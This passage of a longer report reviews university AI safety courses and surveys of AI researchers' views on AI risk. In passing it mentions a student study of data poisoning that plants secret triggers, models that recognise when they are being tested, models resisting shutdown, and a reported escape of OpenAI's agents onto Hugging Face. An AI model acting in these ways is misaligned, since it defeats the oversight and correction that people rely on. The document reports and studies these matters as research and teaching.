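For the midterm assignment, students reproduced one of five AI safety papers with a small change, such as a different model or dataset. For the final project, most worked in groups of two to four. They either did a longer version of the same exercise or tried something more open-ended, then wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. Barak offered to reimburse about $50 per group for the midterm project and $500 for the final one, though most groups spent much less.

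Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) includes some good work. One project retested Anthropic's finding that a model can sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers have inserted into its internal activity. The small open model the students used named the concept only 20% of the time, and the result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. But the model could classify how strongly the concept had been inserted with up to 70% accuracy. In another project, students trained 175 copies of a model on data with different amounts of poisoned examples, which teach a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. The trigger worked half the time once 3.6% of the data was poisoned. Near that level, the same data produced a working trigger in some runs but not others.

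Rinberg likes reproductions partly because they are easy to mark. A student has to understand a paper to recreate its main graph, and a teaching assistant can compare the two graphs in a minute. The small change is meant to stop students from simply running a coding agent on the paper's original code. The course encouraged students to use AI and expected more ambitious work in return. Rinberg foresaw that AI might eventually make these assignments too easy. Coding agents have since improved so much that a successful reproduction is now much weaker evidence that the student understood the paper.

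It may still be useful to the field. Rinberg thinks that many AI safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and that universities should test when those results don't hold. Companies have little reason to spend a month on someone else's experiment, but students need the practice anyway.

Staff introduced the final project in early November and set a deadline of 3 December for the paper. Students asked for more time, as students in the 2021 Cambridge course had. Rinberg agrees that projects should start earlier and would also publish the marking criteria with each assignment, which staff did not always manage in the first year.

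The course needed a professor and four assistants. Each group had to write a one-page proposal and discuss it with an assistant. So many groups chose Rinberg, the assistant most enthusiastic about AI safety, that Rinberg had to limit meetings to 30 minutes. Rinberg also collected a long list of project ideas, and students used about five of them. Rinberg does not give the total hours but stresses that the course took a great deal of time. A university that wants to copy it will need an assistant as committed as Rinberg, as well as a well-connected professor. A grantmaker who replied to Rinberg's account offered possible help with administrative costs.

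### What the Harvard students thought

Harvard sent its evaluation to 65 students and 44 responded, but no more than 35 answered any one main question. Of the 35 who rated the course overall, 23 called it excellent. The average rating was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Feedback on students' work scored 3.59, slightly below the department's average of 3.68.

Students in the Harvard course reported spending an average of five and a half hours a week on it outside class. Adding the 13 lectures of nearly three hours each brings the total to over 100 hours, more than three times the length of BlueDot's technical course. Even so, ten of the 32 students who answered found the course easy or very easy, and only five found it difficult. The entry requirements included proofs and information theory, yet one student thought the course used no real mathematics. Several wanted more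 technical lectures or problem sets.

Harvard also asked whether the course had affected students' plans for future study or work:

| Answer | Students |
|---|---|
| Very much so | 9 |
| Quite a bit | 9 |
| Moderately | 8 |
| Somewhat | 5 |
| Not at all | 1 |

These numbers are encouraging, but they cover only half the class. Students also weren't asked in which direction their plans had changed, and there is no comparison with other graduate seminars, some of which presumably also influence students' plans.

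In their written answers, students described quite different conclusions from the course. One now considered AI safety the most important problem in the world and wanted to work on it. Another took misalignment somewhat more seriously but still expected the main harms to be job losses, scams and cyberattacks. A third had never believed that AI would take over in the short term and felt that the course had confirmed this view. A fourth, who was interested in what makes models capable, concluded that safety research was worth following because it can also produce better models. This range of views is roughly what one would hope for from a class that did not select students for agreement, but the fourth answer will not reassure people who worry that safety courses speed up AI development.

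The harshest critic wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". This student wanted far more argument, including with the guest speakers, and pointed out that people are unlikely to say anything controversial when nearly every session is posted on YouTube. Most of the class seems to have disagreed, since 27 of 29 said they felt comfortable expressing controversial views. But in a separate survey answered by 21 students, Rinberg found a fairly strong desire for more critical discussion.

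### An instructor who works for OpenAI

Barak divides the week between Harvard and OpenAI's alignment team. This is an obvious conflict of interest, because Barak was teaching students to judge the safety of AI companies' products while working for one of those companies. Some of the students may well have wanted a job there.

The course page disclosed the conflict of interest and told students they could complain to Barak, the other staff or the university administration. It said the course would discuss several companies' models and encouraged students to use them. Barak said the course would be a success if its graduates worked on safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. Barak also invited outside speakers, but admitted midway through the term to being unsure how well these measures were working. OpenAI's staff accepted invitations more often, and Barak knew the company's methods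 best.

The course schedule names ten guests. Four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. Only Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research came from outside the big AI companies, although Barak had also arranged for a speaker from METR. One OpenAI employee was the only guest listed for content policies, and another was the only guest listed for economics. Barak's precautions therefore did more to prevent bias towards OpenAI over its rivals than bias towards the industry over its critics.

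OpenAI has said that it wants to develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement, or building better versions of itself. One reader of Rinberg's account considered this extremely dangerous and feared that a course so close to the company would pass over such dangers and concentrate on short-term harms. However, Barak devoted a whole lecture to recursive self-improvement and set readings on how it might lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. Another reader replied that Barak's job was acceptable as long as students learned that many reasonable people consider the AI companies' behaviour highly irresponsible.

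That is a better standard than disclosure alone. Disclosure gives students a reason to be careful, but those new to the subject can't tell what the reading list has left out. It would help more to have a second instructor, with no ties to the companies, choose some of the readings.

Excluding industry researchers altogether would be a mistake. Few people outside the companies know in detail how the most capable models are trained, and a guest lecture can provide that knowledge without giving the speaker control of the syllabus. Students also named the guest lectures among the best parts of the course. The schedule for Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025) lists Barak as a guest in March, presenting OpenAI's method of teaching models to reason about written safety rules before they answer.

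Barak's own guest list has since become more varied. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones spoke on economics in the autumn 2026 course, according to its lecture notes (Barak, 2026). The guests on recursive self-improvement were the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has publicly criticised the company.

### A course without programming

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a graduate course at the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo that compressed a normal 14-week term into seven three-and-a-half-hour classes on Wednesday mornings. In 2024 it had 35 students, including exchange students, some of them undergraduates. Many used AI tools regularly but had little vocabulary for describing what could go wrong with them. The students' backgrounds varied so much that the instructors left out programming.

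The course began with machine learning and how generative models work, then moved on to alignment. A typical morning included a 100-minute lecture or guest talk and an hour for fixed groups of five or six to prepare a short presentation. For the midterm, each group chose a failure, such as a chatbot making things up, and sketched how to test for it and reduce it. The final project was a fuller plan that covered who might be harmed, which tests to run and what result would count as success.

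Students at Harvard had to run their experiments, while those at Shibaura only had to design them. The design-only approach opens the subject to people who can't program and requires no computing resources. But a flaw in the plan, such as a test that measures the wrong thing, may not show until someone runs the experiment, which the Shibaura students didn't do.

The university sent all 35 students an anonymous, voluntary survey at the end, and 19 replied (54%). It asked how far they had achieved three aims:

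| Aim | Sufficiently | Somewhat | Neutral | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basics of machine learning | 13 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Range of applications | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning about ethics and safety | 11 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

For each aim, 16 of the 19 respondents felt that they had at least somewhat achieved it, and 16 said they were satisfied with the course. Counting the students who did not reply, the share of the class that achieved each aim could range from 46%, if none of them did, to 91%, if all of them did.

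Even a complete set of replies would show only how much students thought they had learned. Students took no test before or after the course, and nobody graded the final reports blind. A student who already knew the basics of machine learning could honestly tick "sufficiently achieved" without having learned anything. Tan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that the survey can't establish cause. They still describe teaching AI's abilities first and safety second as effective, but the survey can't support that claim because no group learned the material in another order.

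The survey does show that a course without programming is workable and that most of those who replied liked it. The comments are more useful than the ratings. Some students wanted to see code, and some thought there were too many guest lectures. Tan and colleagues plan to add instructor-run demonstrations of five to eight minutes and to test students before and after the course. They also report that one of the seven groups turned its project into a paper for a workshop at ICLR 2025. That is impressive for a course with no programming, but it is little evidence of how the other six groups did.

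### Stanford, Princeton and a published comparison

Tan and colleagues also compared several universities' published syllabuses to see which courses gave students structured practice in technical safety work, such as attacking a model or reproducing a paper. They found more such practice abroad than in Japan, where courses tended towards ethics and general knowledge of AI. The University of Tokyo's *AI and Social Justice*, for example, covers fairness in areas such as hiring and policing.

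Their ratings of individual courses are less reliable. They rated Stanford's CS120 "Yes", their label for courses with substantial, compulsory technical practice. But according to the course page from Stanford (2024), the final project can be a literature review or policy recommendations, so a student could apparently pass without running an experiment. They rated Princeton's COS597Q "Limited", although they write that its students do coding projects that reproduce or extend safety papers.

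Half of the grade in Princeton's more recent course, COS 598A, depends on a technical project in which teams of two or three state a hypothesis and choose the data, models and measures to test it.

| Course | What students are marked on | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard CS 2881r, autumn 2025 | Reproducing a paper, final project | Required |
| Princeton COS 598A, spring 2025 | Project 50%, debates 35%, participation 15% | Expected in the project |
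| Stanford CS120, autumn 2024 | Weekly quizzes, project (a third), peer reviews (a tenth) | Optional in the project |
| Shibaura, 2024 | Final presentation and report 50%, midterm 30%, attendance 20% | None |

Students at Princeton debate research papers, in a format that would probably have pleased Harvard's harshest critic. One student presents a paper in at most eight minutes, two attack it and two defend it. The two attackers can't just call the experiments unconvincing but must say which experiment is missing. The rest of the class scores the paper before and after the debate, on a scale like the one conference reviewers use, and then sees how far the average moved. Other courses could easily copy this and use the same before-and-after vote for a claim about AI risk.

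Stanford's course focuses more on present-day problems. It covers fairness, the effects of training data, attacks on models, interpretability and the tendency to treat AI as human. One lecture was called "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype", and the last topic was the supervision of very advanced AI. According to the course page, white men in rich countries wrote much of the literature on existential risk, and the instructors deliberately chose readings from a wider range of scholars. Stanford (2025) scheduled the same opening lectures for the following autumn.

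### What universities call AI safety

A course's title doesn't reliably show whether it covers catastrophic risk. Most of the courses listed by Stanford's Center for AI Safety are engineering courses, with titles such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* and *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*. In this tradition, a system is safe if it reliably does its job, for instance if a robot moves around without hitting anyone. These courses teach testing methods that many AI safety researchers could use, but a student could take several without hearing the argument that an AI system might seek power.

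Courses also differ in what they mean by "alignment". UMass Amherst's *AI Alignment* (*Computer Science 690S*, 2026) concentrates on how machines can learn what people want from demonstrations, preferences and other feedback, which is one part of the alignment problem and has many uses in ordinary products. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) is for mathematics graduate students in Toronto, and the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) is a master's course on language models and agents.

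Law schools teach the subject by examining institutions and motives. Harvard Law Today's *Are you an AI idealist, alarmist, or skeptic?* (2026) describes a course on the values, incentives and anxieties behind AI. Princeton's course teaches computer scientists some of this material, with readings on competition law and on who should pay when AI causes damage.

Machine learning students can benefit from all of these courses. An ethics course may lead them to ask who a hiring program harms, and an engineering course may teach them to test it properly. Neither replaces a course on catastrophic risk if the aim is to help them form a view on whether advanced AI could escape human control.

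Nobody seems to have counted how many universities teach AI safety for credit. Tan and colleagues call their comparison illustrative and give no total. Any count would depend on what qualifies as an AI safety course, since Stanford alone could contribute one or about ten. The number of students would be more informative. The Toronto course has room for 60, Harvard's had about 70 and Shibaura's had 35. It would take well over a hundred courses of this size to teach as many people as BlueDot has alumni.

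## What AI researchers think of AI risk, and what changes their views

Few working AI researchers take AI safety courses, so most of the evidence about their views comes from surveys, long interviews and one organisation's phone calls. This evidence gives a fair picture of what researchers believe, but it is much weaker on what changes their minds, because the studies are small and mostly rely on participants to report whether something affected them.

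### What researchers know about AI safety

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked people in machine learning how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from their own subject. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. The list also included around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where Field ran the survey.

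| Concept | Know it well or fairly well | Have never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Coherent extrapolated volition is the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. It is a niche term, and most safety researchers could do their jobs without it. Instrumental convergence matters more because many AI takeover scenarios depend on it.

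These numbers look less damning when compared with those for the other half of the list. Some 43% of respondents knew just as little about empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data, though many of them presumably do this in their work. People can know an idea without knowing its name, and this applies to safety too. In the same survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts.

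Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a risk deserves attention and still think people exaggerate it.

Respondents who knew the safety terms worried more. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Those who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers). Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

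The survey can't establish that, though it would be good news for anyone who runs a course. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The sample also includes perhaps ten safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry a great deal. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The correlation is so weak that these few people could account for much of it. Recalculating it without them would be easy and far more informative about ordinary researchers.

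### How worried researchers are

The most quoted figure on researchers' fears comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed the field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. (Its methods *FAQ* described the 2024 results as "coming soon".) In 2023 it asked researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

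Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take the survey. He read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 2,778 people, or about 14%, answered. If many sceptics reacted as Dietterich did, the true median is lower than 5%.

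O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, made a similar criticism and took a different approach. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. In one open-ended question, respondents named the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

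The results don't quite support O'Donovan and colleagues' interpretation that researchers see AI as a normal technology. Their question measures which worry comes first, while AI Impacts measured how likely people think one particular disaster is, so both results can be right. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of an internet full of fake videos at 100% could reasonably name the videos as their main worry. The categories also overlap. Another 4% named alignment and control, and some who named malicious use were presumably thinking of large-scale harm.

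In the same survey, 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought that the risks were greater. But according to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten respondents said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should.

The typical researcher in these surveys accepts that something could go terribly wrong with AI, but considers it unlikely and finds several other worries more pressing. Organisers can therefore expect that researchers usually won't dismiss the whole subject.

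### The 97 interviews

Surveys give little idea of why researchers hold these views. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, who was not an AI researcher, interviewed 97 AI researchers. *Interviews*, a summary of the project, says that 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and that the other five were chosen through recommendations. Random selection kept Gates from picking people who were likely to be sympathetic, but those selected could decline to talk, so people with no patience for the subject are probably missing.

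Most interviewees (76%) had heard of AI safety, but fewer (41%) had heard of AI alignment. Three quarters said at some point in the interview that humanity would eventually build AGI. Of these, 32% thought it might happen within 50 years, and 40% said 50 to 200 years.

Gates then put two arguments to the interviewees, who were split on both. The first was that a highly intelligent system will fail to pursue exactly the goal its designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such a system will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting it off or restricting it, since either would interfere with its goals.

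Gates contacted the interviewees again five to six months later, and 95% responded. Of those, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new at work. Even if the interview had no lasting effect on those who didn't respond, the 51% would fall only to about 48%.

These figures are still hard to interpret. A lasting effect on someone's beliefs need not mean more concern, since they might just understand better why they disagree. Interviewees may also have been polite to an interviewer they had enjoyed talking to. And there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have changed their minds anyway in a year when AI was improving quickly. Gates could have drawn a second random set of authors from the same conferences and, without interviewing them first, asked them six months later whether their beliefs about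 AI had changed.

Some of the other figures depend on whom Gates chose to ask. When interviewees rejected both arguments or thought AGI would never happen, Gates was less likely to ask whether they would like to work on alignment, so as not to annoy them. Of the 55 people with an answer to that question, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. If none of the 42 interviewees without an answer were interested, the share drops to 13%. Gates also tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved whether they had changed their minds during the conversation. Of the 58 who were asked, 24 said yes, which is 41% of that group but only about a quarter of all interviewees.

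This was a sensible way to hold a conversation, but it made the responses harder to measure. Asking an irritated professor every question produces cleaner data, but probably also shortens the interview.

### Why researchers disagree

Among the 22% of interviewees who thought that humanity would never build AGI, the most common reason was that they couldn't see it coming from progress at the time. Later progress has weakened this objection more than the others. Some interviewees were already wavering, as nine of the 30 who said at any point that AGI wouldn't happen went on to estimate when it might.

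Others accepted that AGI would come but thought that developers would solve alignment along the way. They argued that companies test their products and fix any problems before release. Engineers do handle most faults this way, including many in chatbots, but the approach works less well for faults that appear only outside testing. In 2022 such faults were hypothetical, but courses now cover models that recognise when they are being tested.

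A related objection was that nobody would give an AI an objective that made it resist shutdown. The argument about incentives doesn't require this, because a system told only to finish a task can't finish it if it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. It is still unclear whether real models that resist shutdown reason this way or are only following ambiguous instructions.

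Some interviewees pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Employees have their own aims and companies mostly survive anyway, so perhaps AI does not need perfect alignment either. This is the best of the objections, and AI control researchers have partly accepted it, since they try to manage without perfect alignment. The comparison breaks down when the system is much more capable than the people supervising it, or when thousands of copies of it share the same flaw. How well it holds short of those conditions is an open question that a course could usefully spend an evening on.

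Other interviewees questioned their own role in addressing the risk more than the arguments for it. Seventeen worried more about people misusing AI than about misaligned AGI, and 11 thought humanity faced greater dangers from other sources. Many assumed that governments, the leading companies or society in general were dealing with the problem. Those who did not want to work on alignment said they had other skills and priorities, or were too far from the forefront to help. Some said they would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

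The evidence that people asked Gates for was hard to provide in early 2022. It is easy to provide now that BlueDot's technical course opens with observed failures, but it is unclear whether those failures would have satisfied the people who asked.

Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from the transcripts of 42 of these conversations, then turned the most common ones into nine statements for people to rate as part of the later survey. The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought of future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch would be enough. People who expected AI to develop its own drives tended to reject these views.

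If beliefs about AI risk cluster like this, answering one objection may not achieve much. Someone who sees AI as a kind of software will take a story about a model resisting shutdown to be about a bug, so the discussion might do better to start with what would distinguish a bug from a goal. The clusters are only approximate, though, because Field linked two beliefs wherever their correlation reached 0.25, a threshold low enough that many people could hold beliefs from different clusters.

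### Which readings researchers liked

Also in 2022, Gates and a colleague tried out some introductory material on 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* gives the results. Every participant went through eight texts and talks in the same order, which took about three and a half hours. They rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and the colleague then combined the three scores into a ranking:

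| Rank | Material | Author | Position in reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *More is Different for AI* (introduction and three posts) | Jacob Steinhardt | 3 |
| 2 | *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | Vael Gates | 7 |
| 3 | *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Sam Bowman | 2 |
| 4 | *Frequent arguments about alignment* | John Schulman | 8 |
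| 5 | *Of Myths and Moonshine* | Stuart Russell | 1 |
| 6 | *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | Paul Christiano | 6 |
| 7 | *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Ajeya Cotra | 5 |
| 8 | *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | Joe Carlsmith | 4 |

Participants preferred technical material that machine learning researchers had written for other machine learning researchers. In written comments, they objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. The pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith did badly, though the organisers acknowledged that these were popular in the effective altruism community and that they had thought the pieces were great. The organisers concluded that the field needed more short technical primers.

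The exact ranking is uncertain. The average liking score was 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, a difference that one reader calculated could easily be due to chance. The gap between the top and bottom is more convincing, because Steinhardt came first and Carlsmith last, or joint last, on all three scales. The fixed reading order may have affected the scores, but it doesn't obviously explain them, since people read some of the better-liked pieces early and others late.

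Reputation may explain more, since participants could see who had written each piece and several of the best-liked authors were well known in machine learning. Another reader proposed giving the same essays to a new group with the names swapped, so that a famous researcher appeared to have written Cotra's. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted there would be enough money or access to researchers to test it. Gates's own talk may be a counterexample, since it came second even though Gates had no reputation in machine learning. But participants knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, which may have made them favor the talk.

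BlueDot's technical course still assigns Cotra's essay as core reading, so it relies on one of the least popular texts in the pilot for much of the argument that misaligned AI could be catastrophic. This may be reasonable, because BlueDot's participants mostly chose to take the course and may have more patience for Cotra's style, and 28 people in 2022 are a weak basis for dropping any text. But a course that wanted more machine learning researchers should at least try an alternative.

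### Liking a text and learning from it

The pilot had no question about whether any of the material had changed people's views. Readers noticed this at once, and one remarked that an article with nothing about AI risk could have won. Steinhardt's posts argue mainly that AI systems develop unexpected abilities as they grow, and barely mention existential risk, while Carlsmith's talk argues directly that AI poses one.

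The ranking may partly reflect how little each author asked the audience to accept. A typical researcher could agree with everything in Steinhardt and carry on as before. Gates's talk seems a better candidate for an introduction, because it is mostly about alignment and what other researchers say about it, and people still liked it. A disliked text can also be useful, since a student annoyed by an argument may spend a week trying to refute it.

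The simplest improvement would be to ask people to estimate the risk before and after reading each text. Even this would not show whether they had understood the argument, since a reader might move from 5% to 20% because the author sounded clever. That reader has learned less than one who stays at 5% but can say exactly which step they reject.

### Choosing arguments to persuade

Readers of the pilot argued about what to do with such results. One suggested starting with uncontroversial material that fits what researchers already believe, and letting them think through the implications themselves. The researchers might then be more open to arguments about existential risk some months later, or even come up with those arguments on their own.

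Another reader found this frightening, because people who choose arguments for their persuasiveness will keep the persuasive ones whether or not they are true, and the technique would work equally well for a false conclusion. The first reader replied that they had never suggested saying anything untrue, and that they would be happy for sceptics to introduce their case in the same gradual way. They thought directing people's attention to a topic was more respectful than pushing them to a conclusion, and they expected the better arguments to win if everyone did this.

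A third, more fundamental criticism was that testing which texts work best assumes the arguments are right and only their presentation needs work. Researchers who know the technology well and still have other priorities may have noticed something the safety community has missed. Gates replied that the interviews did ask researchers for their reasons, but also suggested that the two groups simply had different goals, since working on AI can be rational for a selfish person even if the risk is high. Different goals might explain why someone continues to build AI, but not why they think the argument about alignment is wrong.

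An organiser can reasonably choose a clear text over a muddled one, or a technical text for technical people, because good teaching often starts with what students know. The choice becomes a problem when a gentler text makes a weaker claim and the organiser hopes that readers will absorb the stronger one without examining it. Organisers can avoid this by telling people at the start where the course is heading. They can also ask informed sceptics whether a text states the disagreement fairly, rather than whether they liked it.

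### Arkose's calls

Arkose set out to speak with hundreds of professionals, roughly as Gates had with 97, but its aim was to recruit them rather than study them. It judged that 46% of the conference authors it reached by email had known nothing about AI safety, and that another 25% had heard only vague arguments. Arkose held 179 calls with these authors in a year and a half, so it reached about 80 people who had known nothing about the subject. That is a small number, but they were established researchers and engineers.

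Staff varied what they told people from call to call. With academics, Arkose often stressed that AI safety was a legitimate field where people could publish at the top conferences and win grants, and staff looked for overlap between AI safety and the person's research. After the call, 114 people set goals for staff to check on later, and Arkose could introduce them to any of 41 advisers with experience in the field.

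According to Arkose, 78% of the people who gave feedback said that the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% of the 311 people its staff spoke with gave feedback, which means about 126 of 162 respondents said yes. If the call had no effect on those who didn't reply, the share falls to about 41% of everyone called. If it helped all of them, the share rises to 89%. The true share is probably closer to the lower figure, because satisfied people are more likely to reply.

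The question is also about involvement rather than opinion. Many of the 132 people who did not come from the emails came through organisations such as MATS and 80,000 Hours and were already familiar with the field. They could truthfully say that a tip about a job had sped up their involvement without having changed their minds. A professor could apply for a safety grant for the same reason they apply for other grants. Arkose's published figure does not separate newcomers, who are of more interest here, from people who were already on their way into the field.

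Participants also answered straight after the call, when it is easy to be enthusiastic. Arkose sent a second form six months later and reports that people had taken concrete steps by then, but it kept most of the details private to protect those involved.

Gates's interviews are better evidence than Arkose's calls that a conversation can affect a researcher's views, because nearly everyone replied, they replied months later, and most had been picked at random. Arkose's calls show that the approach can run every week for a year and a half with funding. In its last appeal, Arkose asked for at least $200,000 on top of its remaining funds to run for another year, in which it expected to make between 300 and 800 calls. That is at least $250 to $670 per call.

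Funders mostly gave no reason for declining. Arkose guessed that they may have feared that bad outreach would permanently discourage senior researchers from engaging with the subject. That fear is reasonable, because a professor who has had one bad conversation about AI risk may not agree to a second. None of the published figures measure how often that happened.

### Testing whether a text or a talk changes minds

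Field's survey included a small randomised experiment, the right method for testing what changes people's views. After rating the nine statements, each respondent read one of four short texts, picked at random by the survey software: Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, an extract from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *WIRED* news article on preventing the misuse of AI. The *WIRED* article served as the baseline because it did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again.

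Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field thinks people with a settled view of AI may resist changing it.

The experiment is too small to support much of a conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, so it could easily have missed a difference of less than roughly half a point on the five-point scale. People who disliked their text may also have been more likely to quit, which would bias the comparison between groups. Five minutes of reading is also a very weak treatment, so a large change in opinion would have been surprising.

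The result at least counts against the simplest version of Field's theory. If researchers were sceptical only because they had never come across the arguments, a clear summary by Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, should have moved them a little more than a news story did. Respondents rated Russell's text the most convincing of the four, but it did not shift their views significantly more than the others. Aschenbrenner's style of argument, which projects AI progress from past trends, drew some scorn, and one respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

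A full evening event seems to change views more, at least among the general public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

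About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Those who had known only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, with nine of the 15 raising them and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

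This was not a study of AI researchers. Half of the 89 respondents worked outside academia, another 13 were retired, and only eight were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. People who attend an author's talk predicting human extinction are also unusual, as their starting estimate of 50% shows. The study had no comparison group. One of its two authors had given the talk, so some respondents may have given the answers they thought he wanted.

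Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew little, whereas in Field's sample people more familiar with the subject were more concerned. After the event, the more familiar people gave lower estimates than the newcomers.

The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest rise of any group. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign of greater clarity, but it could equally be a cause for concern, because an hour with one eloquent speaker is little reason to feel more certain about existential risk. A longer course would do well to check whether its participants have become better informed as well as more confident.

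### What AI progress has done without any teaching

In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047, 13 years earlier. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys. No course has shifted the forecasts of thousands of researchers by that much.

Comparisons between different surveys are much less reliable, because asking the question differently changed the answers as much as the release of ChatGPT did. In Gates's interviews, only about a quarter of all participants thought that AGI might arrive within 50 years, but AI Impacts surveyed a similar group of researchers in the same year and got its median of 2060.

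Since 2023, news about AI has become harder to ignore. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters expected. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote of working in AI for ten years and being surprised every few months by the speed of progress, despite repeatedly updating predictions to allow for it.

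Chan's account is good evidence that progress can change an expert's expectations, but the number of signatories (1,171) isn't, because many of them had been worried for years. John Schulman, who signed, had already written one of the eight pieces in the 2022 reading pilot. It is also unclear what share of the employees who saw the statement signed it, because the number who decided not to is unknown.

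The same caution applies to the people in the news in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint, and that one researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic in protest at the race. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science there, posted in support. Hubinger had led one of the two discussion groups in the Cambridge trial of 2021, so his concern about AI predates recent events.

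*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports an autumn 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2024, four in ten of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, which is a much milder position. This suggests that opinion has shifted a good deal in two years, but the surveys questioned different samples, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

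Progress in AI may not always make people more worried. A researcher might see that today's chatbots mostly do what people ask and conclude that alignment is easier than the pessimists predicted. At the Harvard event, Kestin suggested that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human goals, which may be why two of the self-described experts lowered their estimates. Rapid progress answers the objection that AGI is too far away to matter, but it does little to settle whether people could control AGI.

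News events make it hard to measure how a course changes its participants' views. A course that ran from June to September 2026 would have coincided with the escape of OpenAI's agents onto Hugging Face, the employees' statement and Coxon's resignation. If its participants ended the summer more worried than they began it, many researchers who didn't take the course very probably did too.

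## What graduates go on to do

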